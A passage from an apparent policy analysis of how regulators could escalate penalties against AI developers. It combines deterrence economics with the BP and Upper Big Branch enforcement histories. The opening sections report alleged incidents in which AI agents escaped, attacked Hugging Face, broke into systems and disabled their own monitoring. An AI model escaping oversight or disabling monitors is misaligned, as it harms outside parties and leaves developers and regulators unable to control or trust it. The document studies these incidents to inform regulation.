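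Earlier sanctions could hardly have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and no agency could have imposed a penalty within three days. The British institute contained its incident in an hour because its security team was watching the network, which suggests monitoring matters more than punishment once an agent has escaped.

But sanctions might affect what developers do before the next incident, and the record on that is less reassuring. The imaginary regulator fined Marlow after about three months. Three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office had sent one round of general questions and California had served a subpoena. The comparison is a little unfair, because Marlow had clearly broken the law and OpenAI may not have. Still, the real authorities escalated no faster than the imaginary one, and developers began selling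 more capable models in the meantime.

### How much comfort to take from 80 incidents

None of the 80 incidents became a catastrophe. This is some evidence that such incidents are not very dangerous, but it is weaker than it may seem. If each incident independently had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 80 incidents would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 7.7 percent. If each had a one in a hundred thousand chance, it would be less than 0.1 percent. In either case, developers would most likely see no catastrophe.

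Even a much higher risk would be hard to rule out. If each incident carried a 3.7 percent chance of catastrophe, a run of 80 without one would still happen about one time in twenty. Few people would guess that the risk from these incidents was nearly that high, and most of the incidents may have been trivial. But no one can be confident that the risk was low without examining the incidents, and California says OpenAI has not given it the details it needs to do that.

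The calculation also treats every incident as equally dangerous, even though later models can do more than earlier ones. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. It also cites an OpenAI research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that finding is right, a good record with July's models is weaker evidence about November's.

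### Who finds out, and when

Much of what the authorities know about these incidents came from the companies. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own records, perhaps months after some of them happened. Virkkunen remarked that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, which suggests that even honest companies will fail to report some incidents.

In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. If the state is right, the company has used a familiar way to slow escalation, since an authority without the facts will struggle to justify the next step. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has separately complained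 about the risk assessments OpenAI publishes. This is also an allegation, but regulators have few sources besides those assessments for information about models the company has not released.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Regulators could do this without starting with fines. The AI Office could have asked on 24 August how often agents had escaped, and an answer in September would have come before several of that autumn's models went on sale.

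## Would a heavy first penalty deter better than a rising one?

A government could make the first penalty so heavy that no company would risk it, instead of moving up the enforcement pyramid faster. This is a form of front-loading, which means imposing severe sanctions or strict controls at or before the first violation. The economic theory of enforcement, which Gary Becker put into its modern form in 1968, supports this idea more than it supports penalties that start low and rise. But the theory works best when the violator can pay and the authorities find out about the violation, and neither is certain with an AI catastrophe.

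### How large the penalty must be

A firm considering a harmful act compares its potential gain with the penalty it expects. If the penalty equals the harm, the firm goes ahead only when it gains more than others lose. If enforcers catch only some violators, the penalty has to be larger to make up for the ones they miss. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection. So if a violation does $1 million of harm and enforcers detect it one time in four, the right fine is $4 million.

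Real penalties often fall far short of this. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that American taxpayers in the mid-1990s could expect to pay about two cents for every dollar of tax they wrongly left out, because audits were rare and the usual penalty was only 20 percent. They also cite an estimate that fines on corporations averaged a third of the harm.

A government can penalize either the harm or the dangerous act. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The government can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using it at all. Both fines deter a risk-neutral owner equally, but the owner is more likely to be able to pay $1 million.

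The limit on what a company can pay matters far more when the harm is enormous. Suppose that releasing a certain AI model carries a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, roughly equivalent to a million deaths at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. The expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. The other $9 billion of expected loss falls on other people, and the company has no financial reason to consider it.

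Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it may cause, so liability doesn't fully deter it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm would ideally choose its spending on precautions, x, to minimise x + q(x)h, where h is the harm and q(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending. A firm that can lose only its wealth, w, minimises x + q(x)w instead, and spends too little. If our company could halve the risk with $2 billion of extra testing, the public's expected loss would fall by $5 billion, but the company would skip the testing because its expected liability would fall by only $500 million.

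A $10 billion charge for releasing the model would solve this problem, because the company could pay it. However, the regulator would have to estimate the risk in advance. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 percent, the charge would be $1 billion, and at 1 percent it would be $100 billion. Informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by more than this factor of 100.

### Charging the risk to near misses

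Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a compromise between penalizing the act itself and waiting for the catastrophe. Under tort law, people can sue those who injure them, and courts usually award damages that compensate the victim. Weil would have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been much worse.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil imagines an incident revealing that an AI system could have done far more damage. In his example, the probability that it would have killed a million people was 0.01 percent, and the probability that it would have wiped out humanity was 0.0001 percent. The court would estimate the expected harm from outcomes too large for anyone to collect damages, and add that amount to the award for the harm that occurred. These outcomes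 include the collapse of the legal system and any harm whose damages would bankrupt the company and exceed its insurance. Weil's understanding is that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion.

Suppose that in our example there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe. The release then causes 0.1 near misses on average, so closing the $9 billion gap takes a penalty of $90 billion per near miss ($9 billion ÷ 0.1), on top of compensation. A company worth $1 trillion could probably survive that, but it would lose 9 percent of its value over an incident that might have hurt very few people.

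If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the charge would be $900 billion, and with fewer than nine it would exceed everything the company owns. Weil agreed, in a reply to readers of his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that his framework wouldn't work very well if decision-makers expected warning shots to be rare.

The charge also depends on what counts as a near miss. If a release led to 80 escapes by agents, roughly the number California alleges at OpenAI, and a court counted them all, the same $9 billion would come to about $110 million per escape. A court with only one incident before it would have to decide whether that incident warranted a charge of $110 million or $90 billion.

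Weil thinks juries needn't estimate the risk precisely, because companies respond to the damages they expect on average. This is mostly right, but awards that are too high don't fully offset awards that are too low, because a company can't pay more than it has. He also worries that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. So he would impose heavier punitive damages where the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. That seems sensible, though it requires a court to understand failures that the developers themselves may not understand.

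An advantage of the proposal is that the government doesn't need to know how to make an AI system safe. The companies have most of the expertise, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to use it, including by delaying a release. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues against critics who would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place.

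American law would have to change first. Courts can award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits them in proportion to compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, $90 billion would be 9,000 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that no court has based punitive damages on harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes, and they could announce the rules in advance, which matters because a penalty can prevent the first violation only if the company expects it.

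### What the largest fines amount to

California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that maximum is $1.5 billion.

The maximum European fine is about a seventh of the $10 billion expected loss from releasing the model, and the Californian maximum is a ten-thousandth of it. The European fine is a sixtieth of the $90 billion charge for a near miss. A company would need revenue of about $333 billion for a 3 percent fine to reach $10 billion.

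The comparison is somewhat unfair to both laws. SB 53's fines are for breaching particular duties, not for the danger the model poses, and California can sue under other laws, as it has with OpenAI. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn, which might cost its developer far more than any fine. Still, neither law's fines come close to what the theory would require in this example.

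### Could the large developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little sign that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. He tests developers against a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thinks it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon couldn't pay that much, because each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. He thinks it would likely bankrupt many smaller developers, and is unsure about OpenAI, which had large losses and few assets it could sell quickly.

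Some of those figures are out of date. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion. Reuters has since reported that Anthropic's figure passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and that OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Both companies now look better able to pay $20 billion, although a high valuation isn't cash, and investors might refuse to put in more money after a disaster.

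This doesn't conflict with the earlier example, because a company can be judgment-proof against one liability and not another. The $10 trillion catastrophe is 500 times the liability that Trout tested and about nine times the $1.1 trillion surplus he reports for the whole American property and casualty insurance industry. No company could pay for it. But his result suggests that ordinary liability can work for large accidents short of catastrophe, at least for the richest developers.

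Trout works for an AI insurance company, but his conclusion weakens a common argument for compulsory insurance. He thinks founders' overconfidence and the race for market share are stronger reasons for it, and he proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents through a specialised insurer. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, because a developer would need an insurer to agree to cover a dangerous system before training or releasing it. An insurer's refusal would take effect before any violation and wouldn't depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk.

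### Rising, equal or falling penalties

Courts and regulators commonly punish a second offence more severely than a first, but economists have had trouble explaining why. *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2001) models people who can commit the same offence twice and must pay both fines out of the same fixed wealth. The government wants to deter everyone while spending as little as possible on detection. Emons finds that it should set the first fine equal to the offender's entire wealth and the second at zero.

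This works because an offender pays the second fine only if enforcers catch it twice. Adding money to the first fine therefore deters more than reserving it for the second. The table applies Emons's conditions to an offence that gains $1 billion for a firm with $10 billion to lose.

| First fine | Second fine | Chance of detection needed to deter both offences |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $8 billion | 50% |
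| $5 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| $10 billion | nothing | 11% |

Few people would want a real regulator to adopt the last row. Emons concedes that anyone undeterred by the first fine will always offend again, since the second offence is free. In *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2004), he finds that a government would keep to the scheme after a first offence if the benefit and the harm were not too large, and that equal fines are best otherwise. An AI catastrophe would be a very large harm, so equal fines seem the better guide.

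Other models do support rising penalties. In a 1991 model by Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld, the government can't observe an offender's illicit gain, but a second offence suggests that the gain is high. Under some conditions, the government should therefore punish the second offence more. This resembles the argument that a regulator learns what kind of firm it is dealing with as it climbs the pyramid, and it has the same weakness, because the government learns about the offender from another violation.

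Accidents provide a better argument for rising penalties. *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) assumes that even law-abiding people sometimes break the law by accident. Falling penalties are still best if the gain from the offence is small, but rising ones are best if it is large. Emons explains that rising penalties make honesty more attractive, presumably because an honest firm doesn't lose everything over one mistake. The second case could easily describe AI developers, who may gain a lot by cutting corners and whose agents have escaped without anyone intending it.

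In the model in Miceli's *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (2012), some people will offend whatever the penalty, and punishing them is expensive. A government can save money by punishing first offences lightly or not at all and repeat offences more heavily, but this means tolerating some early offences.

Let D be the share of offenders that a penalty can deter, h the harm from an offence, and C the cost to society of imposing a penalty large enough to deter them. In one of Miceli's cases, rising penalties are better when

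D × h < (1 − D) × C.

If penalties can deter half of offenders, rising penalties make sense only when the harm is smaller than the cost of punishment. If the harm is a thousand times that cost, they make sense only when penalties can deter fewer than about one offender in a thousand. So the case for tolerating early offences becomes very weak as the harm grows. Miceli himself suspects that economic models leave out an important reason for rising penalties, which is that such penalties "feel right".

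A legislature may also cap the penalty for a first offence, as California has done. Müller and Schmitz, in *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted*, find that an especially heavy penalty for a repeat offence is then typically best, because the prospect of it also discourages the first. This is a reasonable fallback for a regulator bound by such a cap, provided that the first offence doesn't cause the catastrophe.

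### Keeping something in reserve

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, raises a different problem with maximal penalties. If a thief will lose his hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. The penalty for a lesser crime has to leave room for a harsher penalty for a worse one, or it gives the offender no reason to stop at the lesser crime.

A heavy first penalty could backfire. If Marlow Systems, the imaginary developer that skipped its weapons test, automatically lost its licence for doing so, the threat of losing it would no longer deter its managers from skipping the other tests or deleting the records. They might even sell the model's weights while they still could.

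But Stigler's argument supports penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence, which doesn't require a mild response to a first offence. A government could fine a company billions of dollars for skipping the test, fine it more for hiding that it had done so, and revoke its licence only for releasing a model known to be dangerous. Each of these penalties could apply the first time. The government would still need to allow for honest mistakes, since Stigler also notes that a first offence may be almost accidental.

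### What studies of companies have found

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes, or standardised measures of how much difference a policy made, from 58 studies of corporate crime. It grouped the studies by whether they tested laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy, or a combination of measures. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and this result varied between types of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

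Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest that consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element may have a substantial effect, but that a mixture of measures will probably have the largest. They compare this mixture to Braithwaite's approach, and Braithwaite cites their review as evidence for it. The review gives his approach only limited support, because a combination of measures can work without a regulator using them in order from mild to severe. The evaluation organisation 3ie gives the review a "low" confidence rating, although it rates *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by much the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), as "high".

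Polinsky and Shavell point out that fines for breaking health and safety rules are often tiny compared with a company's assets, so punishment may have had weak results partly because the penalties were small. We can't conclude from research on ordinary fines that heavy fines don't work, or use it to predict how a company would respond to the prospect of losing $90 billion.

The emphasis on inspections fits criminologists' general finding that individuals respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the sentence. In the simplest economic model, chance and severity are interchangeable, so a guaranteed $1 billion fine deters as well as a one in ten chance of a $10 billion fine. But once the fine equals everything the company owns, a government can increase deterrence only by improving detection. Inspections can also find a violation while it is still going on, which reduces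 exposure.

### Would companies hide their incidents?

A heavy penalty for near misses gives companies a strong reason to hide them. Suppose a near miss happens inside a company's own systems, where outsiders would discover it only one time in ten, and the penalty is $90 billion whether the company reports it or outsiders discover it. Reporting it costs the company $90 billion, while keeping quiet costs $9 billion on average. The company would probably keep quiet, and the regulator would lose both the information and most of the deterrence.

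The usual reply is to penalize companies less for incidents they report than for incidents they hide. Reporting is cheaper if the penalty for a reported incident is less than the penalty for a hidden one multiplied by the chance of discovery. If that chance is one in ten, a company would do better to report and pay $90 billion than to hide the incident and risk a penalty of a little over $900 billion. This wouldn't weaken deterrence, because the company would expect to pay at least $90 billion per near miss either way.

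This works only if discovery is likely enough. If outsiders would find one in twenty hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $1.8 trillion, more than the company is worth. The most the regulator could charge for a reported incident would be about $50 billion, so part of the original gap would remain. Existing law is much further from this arrangement, since SB 53 caps the fine for failing to report an incident at $1 million.

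A company can also avoid looking for violations. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records, and it might have been less eager to search if each discovery could cost it $90 billion. To keep companies looking, the law would have to punish incidents a company carelessly missed almost as severely as those it hid. A court would then also have to judge how well the company had searched, to avoid being harsh on one that searched honestly and overlooked something.

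Victims sometimes report incidents themselves, as Hugging Face did in July, but an incident that stays inside a company has no outside victim to report it. Heavier penalties could make companies less open. But if California is right, OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of its cases when penalties were small, so light penalties don't guarantee openness either.

If a government is unlikely to discover a near miss on its own, it may have to waive most of the penalty to get the incident reported. That could be worthwhile when the next incident might be catastrophic. A $90 billion payment doesn't fix the fault that caused the near miss, but a prompt report might let the regulator stop the model before the fault causes something worse.

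## Did rising penalties change BP before Deepwater Horizon?

The oil company BP faced growing penalties in the years before its worst accident. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005, and the American workplace-safety regulator responded with its largest fine up to then. In October 2009, the regulator proposed a fine four times as large. Less than six months later, a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well) destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and spilling more than 200 million gallons of oil.

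Several agencies imposed BP's penalties for different offences, and the agency responsible for the Gulf well imposed none of the large ones. BP had also not paid the largest fine when the well blew out. Its case is therefore weak evidence that rising penalties don't work on firms that can cause disasters.

### The accidents and the penalties

The warnings began well before Texas City. Within two weeks in 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam main and a refinery fire. British inspectors concluded that managers had been too slow to notice and correct deteriorating performance, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on Deepwater Horizon. In 2003, a gas line ruptured on a BP platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane, but the gas did not ignite. BP admitted that it had let pipes corrode and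 paid a $290,000 fine.

In September 2004, an accident at Texas City killed two workers. BP agreed to pay $102,500 over the accident, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to pay $21 million in Texas City refinery settlement*, but only about a year later, when it also settled the case over the refinery explosion. The mild penalty therefore came too late to warn BP before the explosion.

The explosion happened when workers restarted a processing unit and overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid and vapour escaped through a blowdown drum, an old type of vent, and a truck engine ignited them. ProPublica's *Furious Growth and Cost Cuts Led To BP Accidents Past and Present* (2010) reports that BP had considered replacing the equipment in 2002 but kept it to save $150,000. That was more than the fine for the two deaths in 2004.

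The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined BP $21,361,500 in September 2005, according to the Department of Energy's *Texas City Refinery Update* (2006). BP also agreed to hire an independent auditor and carry out all of the auditor's feasible recommendations. OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* gives the deadline as 22 September 2009, exactly four years after the settlement.

In March 2006, a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. BP had not run a cleaning and inspection device through the line for eight years.

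Criminal penalties followed in October 2007. BP agreed to plead guilty to a felony over Texas City and pay $50 million, and its Alaskan subsidiary agreed to plead guilty over the spill and pay $20 million. Each accepted three years' probation. The Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million* (2007) notes that the Texas City case was the first prosecution under a provision Congress passed in 1990 to prevent catastrophic releases. On the same day, BP agreed to pay about $303 million for manipulating the price of propane, more than four times the combined penalties for the explosion and the spill.

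When OSHA returned to Texas City in 2009, it counted 270 failures to correct hazards covered by the settlement. It proposed the legal maximum of $7,000 a day for each failure over thirty days, which came to $56.7 million. It proposed another $30.7 million for 439 new violations that it considered wilful, meaning that BP had knowingly disregarded the law or been plainly indifferent to safety. The Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, announced the total of $87.43 million on 30 October.

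The table compares the main safety penalties with BP's worldwide profit, rounded, in the year of each.

| Date | Authority and matter | Penalty | BP's profit that year | Time BP took to earn the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | OSHA, Texas City explosion | $21.4 million | $22 billion | 8 hours |
| October 2007 | Justice Department, Texas City explosion | $50 million | $21 billion | 21 hours |
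| October 2007 | Justice Department, Alaskan spill | $20 million | $21 billion | 8 hours |
| October 2009 | OSHA, uncorrected and new hazards (proposed) | $87.4 million | $17 billion | 45 hours |
| November 2012 | Justice Department, Deepwater Horizon | over $4 billion | $11.5 billion | 4 months |

A fine that is small beside a company's profit can still deter if it exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. At Texas City, breaking the rules may have saved BP more than the fine. In 2010, BP agreed to spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery. If a company could earn 8 percent a year on $500 million, putting off the spending for four years would earn it about $180 million, twice the record penalty that OSHA proposed. This is only an illustration, since BP had already spent money on improvements and might not have planned the delay.

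### What the injury figures left out

BP's managers could point to good safety figures throughout these years. The company reported in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. Signs told workers to hold handrails, and drivers put a small yellow raft under each parked truck to catch dripping oil.

These measures mostly concerned personal safety, which means preventing falls, vehicle accidents and other injuries to individual workers. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials under control, for example by maintaining pipes, testing alarms and designing equipment that fails safely. A company can get much better at preventing falls without reducing the risk of an explosion.

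After the Texas City explosion, BP set up a panel under former secretary of state James Baker to review its refineries. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, found that management had failed to distinguish personal safety from process safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reached a similar conclusion in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, and Texas City had no culture of reporting bad news. Yet an internal BP report written a few months before the explosion described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" at the refinery.

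Injury figures hide this danger because minor injuries are common and explosions are rare. Suppose a refinery cuts its minor injuries from 100 a year to 50, while the annual chance of a major explosion doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent. The refinery will probably look safer, because everyone can see the drop in injuries, while the chance of getting through five years without an explosion falls only from 95 percent to 90 percent. Someone would have to count overdue inspections, failed alarms and small leaks to notice the higher risk.

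OSHA made much the same mistake as BP. The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had focused its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates and done too little to enforce its process-safety rules at plants like Texas City, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* (2007). OSHA started a national programme of process-safety inspections at refineries in June 2007, but the programme did not cover drilling rigs.

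The commission called BP's recent record in the Gulf "reportedly excellent". ProPublica's reporters were more critical, noting that BP had 23 spills of more than 50 barrels there between 2000 and 2009, against 21 for Shell, which produced more oil. Their figures work out to about 26 spills per billion barrels produced for BP, 16 for Shell and 32 for Chevron. A regulator who looked only at spill counts would have had little reason to single out BP. A better warning came in 2005, when BP's Thunder Horse platform nearly sank because engineers had installed valves backward.

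An AI developer could have a similar gap in its records. It might count harmful answers to ordinary users, which are common and easy to measure, and steadily reduce them without getting better at controlling an agent that disables its monitoring.

### Several agencies and no overall record

OSHA did not regulate BP's drilling in the Gulf. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, regulated that drilling and also collected the government's income from offshore oil. Grossman (2011), summarising the commission's findings, describes these two roles as an inherent conflict, because the service had a reason to maximise revenue from the companies it regulated.

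The Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator, imposed small fines. Its *Outer Continental Shelf Civil Penalties* reports that all offshore operators together paid 529 penalties between August 1990 and the end of 2008, averaging about $39,000 each. The total, $20.75 million, was less than OSHA's single fine on BP in 2005. The service normally had to give a company time to correct a violation before fining it, but BSEE's *2004 Civil Penalties* explains that a 1990 law removed that requirement where the violation threatened serious or irreparable harm. The law therefore let the regulator skip a step for grave hazards, but the fine it could then impose was still small.

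The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came closest to judging BP's conduct as a whole. It can bar repeat offenders from federal contracts, and Jeanne Pascal, one of its lawyers, spent 12 years deciding whether to recommend this for BP. In early 2004, an Alaskan mechanic told her that pipelines were badly corroded and that BP was manipulating inspection reports. Eventually 35 to 40 workers came to her with complaints. BP's lawyers investigated the allegation of falsified data and reported finding no evidence for it.

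Pascal took her documents to the EPA's criminal investigators, who told her they had nothing to investigate until there was an accident. The Justice Department gave her a similar answer after an FBI agent visited the oilfield. BP's probation for an earlier crime in Alaska then ended, which removed most of her leverage. The pipeline burst in March 2006. She had found a precursor, but the authorities she approached believed they could act only on a crime or an accident.

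After BP's convictions, federal law automatically barred the facilities involved from government contracts, but the rest of the company remained eligible. ProPublica's *EPA Officials Weighing Sanctions Against BP's US Operations* (2010) quotes Pascal explaining that the agency avoided a company-wide ban because the military needed BP's fuel. Yet in 2009 a Defense Department official responsible for fuel contracts had told her office that the department could cope with whatever her office did to BP. Agencies may have treated BP as more necessary than it was.

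ProPublica's *Latest Sanction Against BP Goes Beyond Gulf Spill* reports that the EPA was close to a decision in January 2010. Pascal had nearly decided to seek a ban when she fell at the office and badly injured her shoulder. She retired on 1 March, seven weeks before the blowout, with the case unresolved. Such an important sanction should not have depended so heavily on one person.

The EPA's *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012) announced a company-wide suspension on 28 November 2012, 31 months after the blowout. During those months, the government granted BP more than 50 new leases in the Gulf. The suspension ended by agreement in March 2014, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *BP Exploration & Production Inc., et al. v. Gina McCarthy, EPA Administrator*.

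No authority had brought together the refinery fines, the pipeline case and the Gulf operations in time to act on them. Carol Browner, the White House environmental adviser, said the administration hadn't considered BP's history when it announced an expansion of deep-water drilling a few weeks before the blowout. Enforcement against AI developers could be divided in the same way. The European Commission, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission have each made their own inquiries, and each may see only part of a company's record.

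### Did escalation fail?

OSHA's treatment of Texas City resembled an enforcement pyramid more than anything else in this history. The agency fined BP, gave it time to correct the hazards, and proposed a heavier fine, $87 million, when it checked and found hundreds uncorrected. But escalation had not gone far by April 2010. BP was contesting every new citation, as EHS Today's *BP Texas City Refinery Contests OSHA Citations* (2009) reported, and had paid none of the new fine.

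BP had some grounds to object. OSHA had counted 29 of the uncorrected hazards twice, and correcting the error reduced that part of the penalty to $50.6 million. BP agreed to pay it in August 2010, four months after the blowout, according to the Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010). In 2012, BP settled most of the 439 wilful citations for $13 million. The Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* explains that OSHA withdrew 110 of them after BP produced further documents, some showing that equipment was out of service or already met accepted standards. If OSHA had closed the refinery at once in 2009, it would have acted partly on mistaken evidence, although hundreds of real violations would have remained.

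The earlier penalties seem to have led to some changes at the refineries. An independent expert, appointed on the Baker panel's advice, reported that BP's American refineries had met virtually all of their 2009 safety milestones on schedule but still had much work to do. OSHA also acknowledged that BP had made many changes at Texas City. But four more workers had died there since the explosion. One was killed when the top blew off a pressure vessel. The other three died in accidents with a lift, an electrical circuit and a loader, so BP had not solved even the personal safety problems it had concentrated on.

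Elsewhere, BP showed less sign of change. Its Alaskan division moved its safety director several levels down the hierarchy, although it had promised the EPA that the director would report to the division's president. BP said the reorganisation would clarify responsibility and improve safety. In November 2009, a frozen pipeline in Alaska split and spilled nearly 46,000 gallons of oil, gas and wastewater, months after workers had warned of problems at the site.

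A company-wide contract ban in January 2010 probably would not have prevented the blowout. The 2012 suspension left existing agreements in place, and a similar one would probably have let BP keep drilling a well it had begun to design in early 2009. Other companies also contributed to the blowout. BP's contractor Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests, and employees of Transocean, which owned the rig, monitored the well inadequately. The threat of a ban might have achieved more than the ban itself, because by 2009 Pascal was demanding extra oversight of BP's Gulf operations as a condition of avoiding one. Closer oversight could have caught some of these mistakes, but no one can know whether it would have.

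A much larger fine might not have been enough either. By late 2012, BP expected the disaster to cost it more than $37 billion, about 1,700 times OSHA's 2005 fine, and it could afford to pay. With that much to lose, BP already had a strong financial reason to prevent a blowout. Its managers took risks anyway, most likely because they didn't understand how dangerous the well was. Fines for neglected maintenance might have helped more than a heavier penalty for the disaster, because they would have made neglect expensive even for managers who expected no accident.

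### How much one company's history can prove

Even if the authorities had escalated faster, a single disaster would be weak evidence about whether penalties work. Suppose effective penalties would have halved BP's chance of a disaster over these years, from 10 percent to 5 percent. The blowout would then have been twice as likely if the penalties had no effect as if they worked. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the penalties had no effect at only two in three.

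Selection bias is also likely to make penalties look less effective in the best-known histories than they are. Deepwater Horizon led to a presidential commission and years of reporting on BP's earlier offences. A company that reformed after a heavy fine and then had no disaster would attract much less attention.

Comparing BP with its rivals can't show whether BP would have been worse without the fines. ProPublica found that OSHA had fined BP's refineries about $109 million since 2000, while Exxon, Shell, Chevron and ConocoPhillips had each been fined less than $360,000. Almost all of BP's total came from the two big Texas City cases. The figures suggest that BP, or at least its Texas City refinery, was unusually bad.

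Comparing BP's American refineries with its Gulf rigs is a little more informative. The refineries had an independent monitor and a regulator checking a list of promised repairs, while the rigs had neither. The refineries made progress, though too slowly. This is consistent with close supervision having done more than fines. But a refinery stays in one place for decades, while a drilling crew meets new geology at every well, so the difference may be due as much to the work as to the enforcement.

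## Why was the strongest mine-safety power unused before Upper Big Branch?

OSHA relied on fines at BP's refineries. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects American mines, could also stop work, and the Mine Act of 1977 gave it a special power to do so at mines that kept breaking the rules. MSHA had never fully used this power when an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. It was the deadliest American coal mine disaster in nearly 40 years.

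Upper Big Branch is a cleaner test of graduated enforcement than BP's case because one federal agency was responsible for the mine, its inspectors were often there, and the law already allowed the agency to impose a severe sanction.

### How the power worked

The power applied to mines with a pattern of serious violations, meaning ones that could "significantly and substantially" contribute to a safety or health hazard. MSHA (2012), an internal review of the agency's conduct before the explosion, describes the process, which began with a written notice to the mine's operator. If inspectors found another serious violation within 90 days, they had to order everyone out of the affected area except the people correcting the problem. They had to do the same for each later serious violation until they had inspected the whole mine and found none.

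Under this power, an operator lost production as well as paying a fine for each serious violation, but the whole mine did not shut. An operator that brought its mine up to standard after the notice might lose nothing.

In 32 years, MSHA issued only one pattern-of-violations notice, in 2008, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals of MSHA's decisions, then modified some of the citations behind the notice, and MSHA did not enforce it.

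### The record of Upper Big Branch

Performance Coal, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, ran the mine. In December 2007, MSHA sent it a letter warning that the mine had a potential pattern of violations. Inspectors had been finding 11.6 serious violations per 100 hours of inspection, compared with 6.2 for all underground coal mines. The company had to reduce its rate by 30 percent in the first three months of 2008. It reduced the rate by 51 percent, so MSHA did not issue a notice.

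The improvement did not last. MSHA issued 517 citations and orders at the mine in 2009, up from 197 in 2008. Some of the increase came from more mining, since coal production more than tripled, and some from more inspection. The West Virginia governor's independent panel found in its 2011 report that inspectors spent 1,854 hours at the mine in 2009, nearly twice as many as in 2007. Citations also roughly doubled between those years, so inspectors were finding violations at about the same rate per hour.

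But the violations had become worse. MSHA calls a violation an "unwarrantable failure" if it involves more than ordinary negligence. Inspectors recorded none at Upper Big Branch in 2007, five in 2008 and 50 in 2009, of which 49 were orders that closed part of the mine. In the six months before the explosion, the mine's rate of unwarrantable failures was more than nine times the average for similar mines.

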